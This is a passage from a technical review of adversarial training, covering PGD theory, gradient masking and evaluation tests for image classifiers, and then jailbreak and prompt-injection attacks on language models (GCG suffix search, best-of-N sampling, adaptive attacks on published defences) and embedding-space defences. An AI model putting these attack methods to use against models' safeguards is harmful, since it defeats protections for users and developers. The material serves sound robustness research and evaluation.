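When only one perturbation reaches the maximum, φ has an ordinary gradient, which equals the gradient of the loss at that perturbation. The developer can then lower the worst-case loss by holding that perturbation fixed and taking an ordinary training step, if the step is small enough.

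Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that stepping down the gradient at any maximiser lowers the worst-case loss, as long as the gradient isn't zero. Their proof correctly shows that the worst-case loss has a positive slope in the direction of the gradient, so moving up the gradient raises it. But it doesn't follow that moving down the gradient lowers it. When there are several maximisers, the worst-case loss can have a kink and rise in both directions. Cevher (2023), in *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, gives a minimal example. The largest value of xδ for δ between −1 and 1 is |x|. At x = 0 every δ is a maximiser, and δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, yet moving x below zero raises |x|.

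Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that their networks violate two of the theorem's conditions. First, ReLU and max-pooling units have points without a gradient, though the authors expected training never to land on one because they are so rare. Second, PGD finds local maxima instead of global ones. They therefore considered a smaller set of perturbations in which the local maximum is the highest point, and applied the theorem there. The training step then makes progress against an attacker confined to that set, but the argument does not show whether it makes progress against attacks from the rest of the box.

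### Two peaks that tie

Cevher's example starts at the minimum of |x|, where no step could have helped. In a network with two weights, a and b, a step can raise the highest loss even when another step would lower it. Suppose both weights start at zero and two distant perturbations of an image tie for the highest loss. Relative to this starting loss, the first perturbation has loss a + 2b and the second has loss a − 2b.

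If the attack returns the first perturbation, the gradient is (1, 2), and a step of size h moves the weights to (−h, −2h).

| Change to the weights | First loss | Second loss | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step down the first gradient | −5h | +3h | +3h |
| Reduce a alone by h | −h | −h | −h |

Although the attack has solved the inner maximisation exactly, the training step still raises the worst-case loss. A smaller learning rate reduces this increase but does not eliminate it.

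Exact ties are rare, so the maximiser may nearly always be unique, as the theorem requires. But the theorem guarantees an improvement only for a small enough step, and near-ties make that step very small. If the first peak is higher than the second by t, the step above raises the worst case whenever 3h is larger than t. The 2017 finding that PGD's final losses are concentrated means t is small for many pairs of peaks. Slides on the work of Robey and colleagues report the same pattern, with optimised perturbations that remain far apart but have similar losses.

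The distance between the peaks matters too. The weight gradient varies continuously with the perturbation, so two peaks close together have similar gradients, and lowering one lowers the other. Distant peaks can have gradients with a negative inner product, as in this example (1·1 − 2·2 = −3), and then a small gradient step that lowers the loss at one raises it at the other. In a real network the two perturbed images share a label, and raising the true class's bias lowers the loss at both, so their gradients agree at least in part. We can't tell from the tie alone how often the rest of the gradient outweighs that agreement.

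Training can recover from one harmful step. If the next attack finds the second peak, the weights move to (−2h, 0) and both losses are at −2h. Random starts can produce this alternation. Suppose that each PGD run ends at the first peak with probability p. The second loss then changes by +3h with probability p and by −5h otherwise, an average of (8p − 5)h per step. On average, the second loss falls if p is below 5/8. If p is above 5/8, it rises while the first loss falls.

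This would be a serious problem for a peak with a very small basin of attraction. At p = 0.99, the neglected loss rises by an average of 2.92h per step, while the developer sees the loss fall on nearly every batch. The example has a deliberately strong conflict, but it shows why a steadily falling PGD loss is not enough to establish the training claim.

The difficulty is milder for losses that are convex in the weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives the version of Danskin's theorem for this case, in which the gradient at any single maximiser is a subgradient. A subgradient is the slope of a line or plane that touches φ and never goes above it. A subgradient step can raise the loss, but a short enough step still brings the weights closer to the best weights. Training therefore converges if the steps shrink suitably. Neural network losses are not convex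 in the weights, so this guarantee does not apply to them.

### Descending on several peaks at once

Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*, published the objection to the corollary and proposed a remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). The developer collects several adversarial examples for the same images and computes the weight gradient for each. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which adapts the method to text classifiers, gives the rule for combining them:

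```
choose shares α1, …, αM, none negative and adding up to 1,
that make the combined gradient  α1·g1 + … + αM·gM  as short as possible,
then step in the opposite direction
```

In the two-weight example, the gradients are (1, 2) and (1, −2). The shortest combination takes half of each and equals (1, 0), so the developer reduces a alone. This works in general because the shortest combination has a positive inner product with every gradient in the collection, unless its length is zero. In that case, no direction lowers all the losses at first order, as with |x| at its minimum, x = 0.

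Latorre and colleagues compared DDi with PGD training on CIFAR-10. In networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (a standard layer that rescales a network's internal values), DDi increased robustness more stably, and faster early on. PGD training still did better in networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, which is the more usual design. The researchers write that current theory can't explain this. Cevher, a co-author, told students that the lack of descent "does not seem to matter" in practice.

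The corollary is therefore wrong, but this has not been a major obstacle. The averaging over random starts described above may be part of the reason, and each training step also averages gradients over many images. DDi doesn't address the neglected peak, because it can only combine adversarial examples that the attack has found.

### A rougher landscape for the weights

The switch from one worst perturbation to another also affects the outer minimisation. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a model that has a single weight θ. The input x is 1, the loss is log(1 + e^(θx)), and the attacker can change the input by up to ε. The worst input is 1 + ε when θ is positive and 1 − ε when θ is negative, so the worst perturbation changes sign at θ = 0.

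At θ = 0, where the model ignores its input, the slope of the worst-case loss jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 when ε = 0.6 and from −0.1 to 1.1 when ε = 1.2. With ε = 1.2, the slope changes from negative to positive, so the worst-case loss is lowest at θ = 0.

Liu and colleagues prove a general version for losses that are smooth before the attack. In ordinary training, the weight gradients at two nearby settings of the weights must be similar. In adversarial training, they can differ by an additional 2εK however close the settings are, where K measures how fast the weight gradient changes with the input. As a result, their convergence theorem guarantees only that very large gradients become uncommon, not that the gradient shrinks to zero. They also prove that for linear classifiers, a large enough ε makes it optimal to give the same answer for every input. Mądry and colleagues' smallest MNIST networks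 ended up doing this too, although they weren't linear.

A perfect attack would not smooth out these jumps, since they belong to the true worst-case loss. A poor inner search is therefore only one possible reason for adversarial training to stall. *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* likewise reports larger and more variable weight gradients than in ordinary training, which slows convergence. Liu and colleagues' remedy changes the size of the box rather than the attack. They start with a small ε, then raise and lower it in cycles. This gave better robust accuracy than a fixed ε without additional computation, and made training less sensitive to the learning rate.

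### When the network learns to defeat its training attack

Adversarial training can fail badly when a one-step attack approximates the inner maximisation. In Cevher's CIFAR-10 results, the accuracy of a network trained on FGSM examples peaked at 42.66% under 40-step PGD, then fell to 1.62% by the end of training. Wong, Rice and Kolter named this collapse catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free* (2020). They found that FGSM with a random start could match PGD training with much less computation, but that robustness could vanish within a single epoch.

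At the end of training, Cevher's network classified 94.22% of FGSM-attacked test images correctly, but only 75.43% of clean ones. The attack therefore corrected the network's answer on at least 18.79% of the test images. Mądry and colleagues saw the same reversal in their FGSM-trained networks and called it label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation, so the network can learn to recognise the label from the perturbation.

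A curved loss can also make the full step useless. Let s be the fraction of the full FGSM step that the attacker takes, and suppose the loss along that path is

```
loss(s) = clean loss + 4m · s · (1 − s)
```

The loss rises at first, so the gradient points the right way. The loss peaks at s = 1/2, where it is m above the clean loss, and returns to its starting value at s = 1. FGSM goes directly to s = 1, so it finds no increase in loss. An attack with a step size of 1/4 reaches the peak in two steps. Training on FGSM examples does not penalise this peak, and can even favour a loss that curves back down.

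Mądry and colleagues' argument about a smaller set of perturbations doesn't apply here, because the FGSM point isn't a local maximum. Adding randomness to the test doesn't reliably expose the failure. Their wide FGSM-trained network had 0% accuracy under PGD, but 95.0% when the attacker took a small random step before FGSM. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that a random start during training doesn't reliably prevent the collapse. They prevented it by adding a penalty that keeps gradients within the box pointing in similar directions, so that one step remains a good approximation.

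The size of the box, set by ε, matters for the same reason. Mądry and colleagues noted that when ε is smaller, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD, so FGSM is a reasonable attack to train on.

### Does a stronger training attack help?

One-step training does surprisingly well until it collapses. The table gives Cevher's results for several training attacks. BETA runs the class-by-class logit search that Robey and colleagues propose, then trains on the strongest result with the usual cross-entropy loss. "Best" means the best version of the network saved during training.

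| Training attack | Clean accuracy, best | 40-step PGD, best | 40-step PGD, final | APGD, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 81.96% | 42.66% | 1.62% | 41.56% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 45.91% | 39.45% | 44.36% |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.02% | 43.94% | 42.56% | 41.44% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 45.22% | 45.00% | 44.32% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 49.20% | 48.70% | 45.27% |

The best FGSM-trained network is only 2.8 points behind the one trained on ten-step PGD when both are evaluated with APGD. So the gradient from a crude attack can move the weights in a useful direction for a long time, but the attack has no safeguard against the network learning to defeat it.

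Lengthening BETA's searches from 5 to 20 steps raised accuracy under APGD by 3.8 points but lowered clean accuracy by 4.9. With ten steps each, BETA and PGD training gave almost identical robustness at their best, although BETA runs nine searches per image. Training with 20-step BETA gave 3.3 points higher accuracy than training with ten-step PGD when the attack was 40-step PGD, but only 0.9 points higher under APGD, which is a better attack.

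BETA's clearer benefit is stability. The PGD-trained network lost 6.5 points between its best and final versions, while the ten-step BETA network lost 0.2. The PGD network showed robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising while accuracy on attacked test images falls. A developer can recover most of that drop by saving the best version.

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) draw on more than 150 networks in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. Their standard attack was ten-step PGD. They warn that using fewer than seven steps often produces gradient masking unless the developer takes special care, and report that using more than ten brought no significant improvement. This suggests a threshold above which additional search during training is mostly wasted.

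They also varied the loss that the training attack maximises, but still used cross-entropy to update the weights. The next table compares cross-entropy with the logit-based margin loss. The last column combines two versions of Auto-PGD with MultiTargeted.

| Loss in the training attack | Training images | 40-step PGD on the margin loss | Strong attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | CIFAR-10 only | 53.87% | 50.80% |
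| Margin | CIFAR-10 only | 54.72% | 48.79% |
| Cross-entropy | with extra unlabelled images | 61.46% | 58.41% |
| Margin | with extra unlabelled images | 61.53% | 55.18% |

Training with the margin loss makes the networks look slightly more robust under the weaker attack, but two to three points less robust under the stronger ones. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking. The result is surprising because attackers often do better with logit-based losses on a finished network. But during training the network adapts to the attack, and a loss that finds more adversarial examples on fixed weights may also be easier for the network to defeat.

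These results seem to conflict with BETA's, since both methods use differences between logits. The difference in results may be because the margin attack makes a single search and can get stuck raising the wrong class's logit, while BETA searches for each class separately. In 2020, Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues made a margin-based attack useful for training by adding a term to its loss to improve its gradient directions. Whether a logit-based attack helps therefore seems to depend on how it searches as well as on what it maximises.

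Variants that change the outer loss can cause masking too. Gowal and colleagues trained a large network with MART, a method that treats correctly and incorrectly classified images differently. The network's accuracy was 71.08% under 20-step PGD and 60.63% under the stronger attacks. The gap is much smaller with ordinary PGD training.

### Where the remaining errors come from

The best evidence for the training claim is that PGD training produces robustness that can be confirmed without PGD. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network on seven-step attacks, and stronger attacks developed over the following years lowered its measured robust accuracy by only a few percentage points. For a tiny MNIST network, researchers used an exact solver to prove that PGD training had increased the average distance to the nearest adversarial example 4.2-fold. Neither result requires PGD to have found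 the true maximum during training.

PGD can find most of the errors that remain on test images, as later attacks on the CIFAR-10 challenge network showed. Yet Mądry and colleagues' wide network classified every attacked training image correctly. The larger problem is that robustness on the training images doesn't carry over to new ones, and a better inner search during training would not directly fix that.

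Gowal and colleagues' improvements fit this explanation. Adding 500,000 unlabelled images raised robust accuracy from 50.80% to 58.41% with the same ten-step attack. Larger networks, weight averaging during training, a smoother activation function and a TRADES loss helped raise it to 65.88%. Enlarging the training box to 9.6/255 while still testing at 8/255 improved the CIFAR-10-only result by one point, which suggests that robustness at 8/255 depends on more than how well the training problem at 8/255 is solved.

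Adversarial training can reduce robust accuracy even when the attacker can compute the exact worst case, as it can for linear classifiers. *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* (Clarysse, 2023) proves this for a high-dimensional linear problem with noiseless data. The effect also appears on image datasets, for visible attacks that remove information about the class, such as covering part of an object. These results are not evidence that training against faint pixel changes also reduces robust accuracy.

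*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that training a linear classifier may never settle if the attacker and developer take turns making their best response. The product xδ from Cevher's example shows how. Suppose the developer chooses x between −1 and 1 to minimise the product, and the attacker chooses δ in the same range to maximise it. If δ is 1, the developer picks x = −1. The attacker then picks δ = −1, the developer picks x = 1, and the cycle repeats forever. Both sides solve their own problem exactly every time, but they never reach x = 0, the choice that protects the developer against every δ. Practical adversarial training takes small steps instead of complete best responses, which can dampen such cycles but isn't guaranteed to eliminate them.

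## Does the finding carry over to language models?

Mądry and colleagues studied images, whose pixels can change by any small amount. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, so an attacker has to swap whole tokens. Most attacks on these models are either jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce harmful content that its developer trained it to refuse, or prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in a document or email that the model processes for another person.

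### Searching over tokens

In one common attack, the attacker adds a string of tokens, called a suffix, to a request. The attacker looks for the suffix that makes a chosen reply most likely, usually an agreeable opening such as "Sure, I can help you with that". The loss measures how improbable that reply is:

```
loss = −( log p(first reply token) + log p(second reply token) + … )
```

Each probability depends on the prompt and the earlier reply tokens. The attacker now wants a low loss, so a search gets stuck at local minima instead of local maxima.

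A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 possible suffixes of 20 tokens. Attacks on language models also have no natural equivalent of ε. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a harmful reply is a failure whatever prompt produced it, so researchers almost always leave the attacker's search unbounded.

The model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the loss has a gradient with respect to those numbers. PGD would follow this gradient in small steps, but nearly all points between two tokens' embeddings correspond to no token, so the attacker has to jump from one token to another. The gradient gives a linear prediction of how the jump will change the loss, and the error of that prediction can grow with the square of the jump's length. An attacker can reduce this error on images by taking smaller steps, but can't shorten the jump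 between two tokens because their embeddings are fixed.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a standard attack since 2023, therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist swaps. It then computes the true loss for a sample of them and keeps the best (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Breadth Beats Depth*). A typical run tests 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total. Each step still tests fewer than one in a thousand of the 640,000 possible single swaps. Rando and colleagues consider such methods extremely inefficient and close to random search.

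Another experiment suggests that the search is poor. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024), an attack on Gemma-7B reached a worse average loss when it could change more tokens, although the extra freedom should only help. The researchers attribute this to a complex loss landscape. The attack had only 1,000 iterations, which may also have been too few to search the larger space.

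### A low loss without a harmful reply

The loss can also be a poor measure of success. *AmpleGCG* (2024) tracked candidate suffixes during an attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that some with a low loss failed while others with a higher loss succeeded. In the failures, the loss was concentrated on the first token of the reply, so the model tended to begin with a refusal.

For example, take a target reply of ten tokens and a model that always outputs its most likely next token. One suffix gives the first target token a probability of 5% and each of the others 99%, for a total loss of 3.09. Another gives every token 70%, for a loss of 3.57. The second suffix produces the whole target reply, while the first probably fails at the first token.

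A model may produce the target opening and still not give a harmful reply. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) shows a suffix that gave the target opening a probability above 60%, but the model continued harmlessly after it. Tramèr and colleagues warned about the same problem, an inconsistent loss, for images. Geisler and colleagues rewarded the attack for replies that another language model classified as harmful. This raised the success rate from 2% to 50% against circuit breakers, a defence that alters the model's internal processing. The earlier attacks had been optimising the wrong quantity, so their failure was weak evidence of robustness.

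### Tests with a known solution

When a text attack fails, either the model is robust or the search is too weak. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) had to ask which was true when two attacks, ARCA and GBDA, mostly failed on the chat model Vicuna. The attacks could change 30 tokens, and they made Vicuna produce a chosen toxic phrase in at most 8% of cases.

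To separate the two explanations, they built tests that they knew had a solution, using the smaller model GPT-2:

1. They took a short piece of text from Wikipedia, such as "Barack", which the model almost always continues with "Obama".
2. They placed many different token sequences in front of it, trying every sequence of a given length or a random million, and recorded the model's next token each time.
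3. They chose the rarest continuation as the target. Putting "The first name [" in front of "Barack", for instance, might make the model continue with a closing bracket.
4. They asked each attack to find any sequence that produced the target.

Brute force passes every test by design. The table shows how often the two attacks passed. In the lower rows, the attacker could change more tokens than the known solution needed.

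| Tokens the attacker could change | Tests GBDA passed | Tests ARCA passed |
|---|---|---|
| Same number as the known solution | 3.1% | 11.1% |
| 2 times as many | 6.2% | 14.6% |
| 5 times as many | 8.8% | 25.8% |
| 10 times as many | 9.5% | 30.6% |

Every test here has a solution, so every failure is a failure of the search. The solutions were rare, since the target continuations had a probability of about one in a million. But a fresh random search with a million tries would pass about 63% of such tests on average, twice ARCA's best rate, though perhaps with more computation.

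The tests use harmless target words, so they don't show that there are prompts that make Vicuna produce harmful text. Carlini and colleagues found evidence of that in models that accept images as well as text. They ran PGD on the pixels for up to 500 steps, with no effective limit on the size of the change, and forced toxic output in 100% of cases on every model they tried. One of these, Mini GPT-4, converts an image into embeddings and feeds them to Vicuna without changing Vicuna's weights. PGD on images therefore succeeded every time against the same language model that had resisted text attacks.

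Images can produce embeddings that no text produces, so this didn't prove that successful text existed. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text attacks would find it. Later that year, the developers of GCG reported a 99% success rate against Vicuna and 56% against Llama 2, although they were trying to make the models comply with harmful requests.

### Do text attacks agree with one another?

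The CIFAR-10 challenge network had almost the same accuracy under each of the best image attacks. Results differ much more between text attacks. *Claudini* (2026) compares 33 published attacks on the task of making a model output ten random tokens, using a 15-token suffix and the same amount of computation. The task has a solution, because the suffix is long enough to contain the target.

On Qwen-2.5-7B, GCG reached an average loss of 7.62. The best published attack reached 4.04, or 2.24 after tuning. An attack designed by an AI agent reached 0.27, and one that began with the target text in the suffix reached 0.04. Most of these searches therefore ended far above an attainable loss, which counts against both the first-order claim and the near-optimality claim for text. No attack was best on every model. On Llama-2-7B, a tuned version of GCG reached 3.05, while the agent-designed attack reached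 4.49. Forcing a model to output random tokens may be harder than forcing a natural reply, so the gaps could be smaller in a real jailbreak.

The concentration claim remains untested for text. There appears to be no published equivalent of the 2017 histograms, which would show the final losses of many runs on one prompt. *Claudini* gives standard deviations, such as 1.9 for GCG on Qwen, but these are calculated across different targets, so they combine differences in target difficulty with differences between runs. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examines 1,200 GCG suffixes and finds that they vary in strength, but it measures how many requests each suffix works on instead of its final loss.

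Indirect evidence suggests that runs differ. Xiao and colleagues replaced one long GCG run with several short ones and continued only the most promising. With the same total number of steps, the success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 43.7% to 78.7%. Part of the gain came from a better rule for choosing among suffixes, since using that rule only for the final choice gave a success rate of 65.2%.

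Even if runs did agree, the result could be hard to interpret. *Snare* (2026) presents a defence designed to trap suffix searches in deceptive local minima. Extending an attack from 1,000 steps to 4,000 lowered the average loss slightly, but the success rate stayed at 0%. This could happen whether no successful suffix existed or many existed that this kind of search couldn't reach.

### Stronger attacks on published defences

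Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most developers had reported attack success rates near zero, often after trying only a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and used much more computation, which raised success rates above 90% for most defences. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

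"The Attacker Moves Second" tested attacks on language models using gradients, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites promising prompts, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. The paper reports that the gradient attacks were unreliable and generally recommends searching over text directly. With images, by contrast, gradient attacks such as PGD found adversarial examples far better than people could.

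On a subset of the tests, the evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. An evaluator relying on the search alone would have missed nearly a third of the vulnerable cases. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because hundreds of people trying different ideas amount to many varied restarts.

### How success grows with the number of attempts

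An attacker can also try random variations of a request instead of optimising. In best-of-N jailbreaking, the attacker submits N such variations and needs only one harmful reply. If each attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The same formula gave the chance of finding a small basin with random restarts.

Requests differ in p, and these differences matter more than the average. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt, whatever the request, while another always fails on 1% of requests and never on the rest. With one attempt per request, the attack success rate is 1% for both. With 1,000 attempts per request, it is over 99.99% for the first model and still 1% for the second.

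*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models how p varies across requests with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The method used 100 samples per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. Some models that looked robust at a few attempts quickly became vulnerable as attempts increased.

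Under this model, the share of requests that survive N attempts eventually shrinks in proportion to N^(−a), where a depends on how many requests have a very small p. If a is 0.5, halving this share takes four times as many attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses earlier measurements that fit such a power law. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the law is clean and attributes a reported speed-up at large N to the limited size of the datasets.

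These curves predict what more attempts of the same kind will achieve. Like the forecasts from PGD restarts, they don't apply to an attacker who changes method. An adaptive search may still succeed on a request for which 1,000 random variations all failed.

### Training on embeddings and activations

PGD becomes usable again if the attacker can change the embeddings directly, as anyone with the model's weights can. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) took signed gradient steps on the embeddings of a few added tokens, without limiting how far the embeddings could move. They counted an attack on a harmful request as successful if the model complied at any point during the run. The success rate was 100% on nearly every model and never below 99.4%, and the attack took orders of magnitude less computation than text attacks. When they optimised one perturbation for many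 requests at once, the final version worked less well than earlier ones, which is another sign that a lower loss need not mean a stronger attack.

An attacker or developer can also perturb activations, the numbers the model computes in its inner layers. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) describes this setting as exactly analogous to image classification.

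Developers use the same idea to reduce the compute that adversarial training needs. R2D2, which trains on GCG suffixes, takes more than 100 GPU-hours for a 7-billion-parameter model. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) perturbs embeddings instead, and *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) describes this approach as orders of magnitude more efficient. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) develops latent adversarial training (LAT), which perturbs activations.

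But the developer then solves the inner maximisation over the wrong set, because most perturbed embeddings match no text and a text attack can lie outside the region searched. *MixAT* (2025) compares several methods on Zephyr-7B. The last column gives the share of harmful requests on which at least one of the tested attacks succeeded.

| Training | GCG success | At least one attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
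| No defence | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| R2D2 (text suffixes) | 0.0% | 77.5% |
| CAT (embeddings) | 5.0% | 70.0% |
| LAT (activations), two versions | 20.0% and 45.0% | 52.5% and 97.5% |
| MixAT (embeddings around rephrased requests) | 12.5% | 15.0% |

R2D2 and CAT nearly eliminated successful GCG attacks, but other attacks still worked on most requests. The LAT model with the better result fell from 56.2% to 22.9% on a general knowledge test, about what guessing would give. MixAT did much better by perturbing the embeddings of requests that a program had rephrased to be persuasive. Its training covers more of the text that attackers use. However, one of the test attacks uses the same kind of rephrasing, and the test did not include the adaptive attacks that defeated many other defences.

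Theory gives some reason to expect protection to carry over from embeddings to text. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) study a simplified transformer that learns linear regression from examples in its prompt. They prove an upper bound on its error under attack, and this bound falls as the embedding perturbations used in training get larger. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites theoretical and practical evidence that training on short adversarial suffixes can protect against much longer ones.

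The benefit isn't guaranteed in practice. *SecPO* (2026) tested six versions of embedding-space training against prompt injection on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Between 2.2% and 7.0% of attacks succeeded afterwards, compared with 1.8% after training on a fixed set of text attacks. The paper went back to text attacks for the rest of its experiments, partly because the attackers it aimed to stop can supply only text.

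## Which experiments tell a benign landscape from a misleading one?

An input loss landscape is benign if ordinary search gets close to the true maximum, and misleading if runs reach similar losses while much higher loss exists elsewhere in the box. Both can produce the same histogram of final losses, so an evaluator has to change the search and see whether the result changes too.

### More steps, then more restarts

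The experiment that takes the least compute is to plot the highest loss found so far on each image against the number of gradient steps. On a benign landscape, the curve rises quickly and then stays flat, and doubling the number of steps doesn't make the attack succeed on any more images. If the curve is still climbing at the end, the attack stopped too early, as the ten-step attacks on logit pairing did.

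*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, reports that gradient attacks at ε = 8/255 generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It also cites a network on which an attack needed a million steps, so an evaluator has to check the attack's convergence curve instead of relying on a standard number of steps.

The next experiment increases the number of restarts while keeping the number of steps fixed. The best loss rises slowly on any landscape, because the best of many draws tends to beat the best of a few. By the earlier record-counting argument, going from 100 to 1,000 restarts produces at most about 2.3 new records per image on average. The size of these improvements is the important measurement, because a large jump after hundreds of restarts means that a much higher peak exists and has a small basin.

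A flat curve doesn't rule out a misleading landscape. With a saturated softmax, the curve is flat at zero from the first step. On the invented 784-pixel landscape, it flattens far below the true maximum. Repeating the experiment with very different step sizes guards against runs that all stop early because of a poor step size, but it does little to find peaks with small basins.

### New starts, losses and targets

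Random restarts can miss a peak that an attacker may reach from a better starting point. To look for such peaks, the evaluator can start PGD from a perturbation that worked on another network or that another attack found. This run ends at about the same loss as runs from random starts if the landscape is benign, but it can end much higher if the landscape is misleading. Carlini and colleagues saw this on their tiny MNIST network, where gradient descent reached the solver's better solution only after a small step towards it.

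For transferred examples, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends a source network as similar as possible to the one under test. If the defence adds a component to an ordinary network, the ordinary network is a good source. The perturbation should make the source network misclassify the input with high confidence, and one that fools several source networks at once is more likely to transfer. Such perturbations showed that the network with a differential-equation block had an accuracy under attack seven points lower than AutoAttack's estimate. The test cannot find loss peaks that no other network shares, including adversarial examples that someone has planted with a secret key.

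Changing the loss or the target class tests whether the false peaks come from the attacker's objective. Attacks that use cross-entropy, use a logit difference, or target each wrong class in turn fool the model on nearly the same images when the landscape is benign, but some of them succeed on many more images than others when it is misleading.

A drop in accuracy alone doesn't show that PGD missed a higher loss, because two points with equal loss can have different predictions. To test the first-order claim directly, the evaluator can compute the cross-entropy loss at the point where the logit-based attack ended, then continue PGD on cross-entropy from there. If this run reaches a loss well above that of the best random restart, the restarts missed a higher maximum of the cross-entropy loss.

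Several losses can still share a weakness. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a kind of masking in which the gradient of one loss term overwhelms those of the others. An attack designed for this problem outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. Changing the loss also cannot fix a gradient that is wrong inside the network, for example at a sudden jump, because every loss depends on that gradient.

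### Searching without gradients or without a limit

A gradient attack has more information than a gradient-free one, so on a benign landscape it should break more images. The gradient-free attack should break very few images that the gradient attack doesn't. Square Attack's extra successes on the MNIST challenge network therefore suggested that PGD's results there were unreliable.

A gradient-free attack doing worse than a gradient-based one is weaker evidence against gradient masking than it appears. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* treats this result as confirmation that most of the tested models do not mask gradients. However, its gradient-free attack, SPSA, estimated each gradient from only 16 samples for most models, and an attack with poor gradient estimates can do worse than PGD even on a network that masks gradients. On the logit-squeezing network described earlier, SPSA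 beat default PGD, which correctly indicated masking, but it still missed about half of the vulnerable digits. Randomised networks are particularly difficult for gradient-free attacks.

Pure random sampling is an even cruder test. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests trying about 100 images with a few hundred thousand samples each. If none of 300,000 samples is misclassified, the network is probably wrong on less than 0.001% of the box. But even a region that small is enough to make the image vulnerable, and it can still have a large basin of attraction.

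Removing the limit on the perturbation gives a test with a known answer. If pixels run from 0 to 1, changing each pixel by up to 0.5 can turn every image into the same grey one. The network gives that grey image a single label, so it can't do better than guessing. On a benign landscape, measured accuracy should fall steadily towards this level or below as ε grows. If accuracy stalls or rises, the attack is failing, as it did on one of the ballot networks.

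This test can also raise a false alarm. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) ran Auto-PGD with no limit on perturbation size on ten images for each of six published robust networks. It failed on all ten images for one network and on two to five for each of the others. They concluded that all six robustness evaluations were unreliable. But one of the six was the network trained with extra unlabelled images, where AutoAttack had lowered accuracy only about two points further than Auto-PGD on cross-entropy. An attack can search the small box around the original image well and still get stuck when it has to move much farther away.

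### A checklist that a masked network can pass

Several of these tests come from Athalye and colleagues, who listed five symptoms of gradient masking:

- One-step attacks work better than multi-step attacks.
- Attacks without access to the gradient work better than attacks with it.
- Attacks without a limit on the perturbation sometimes fail.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
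- Raising ε does not raise the attack's success rate.

Each symptom shows that a search did worse than it should have. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case, but researchers began to treat a defence with none of the symptoms as free of masking.

*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample, a defense called parametric noise injection. The defense adds random noise to a network's weights or layer outputs and learns during adversarial training how much to add. Its developers had reported none of the five symptoms. Popovic and colleagues attacked it with ten-step PGD and five restarts, then repeated the attack with each gradient averaged over 25 draws of the noise.

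On 100 ImageNet classes at ε = 4/255, an adversarially trained network without noise had 50.94% accuracy under PGD. Adding noise to the weights appeared to raise this to 60.60%, but accuracy fell to 44.50% when PGD used gradients averaged over draws of the noise, so the noise had made the network less robust. Popovic and colleagues found the same reversal in all 16 noisy networks they tested, including six transformers, for which they averaged over five draws.

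The noise weakened PGD without stopping it, which may be why the checklist missed the problem. One-step FGSM left 71.24% accuracy on the network above, so the multi-step attack was still clearly better. The checklist is good at detecting searches that fail badly, but here the error was about 16 points. The network also kept much of the robustness it had gained from adversarial training. Popovic and colleagues relied on the developers' report for the checklist results. They recommend adding averaged gradients to the checklist, but acknowledge that it could still miss some masking.

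### Planting an adversarial example

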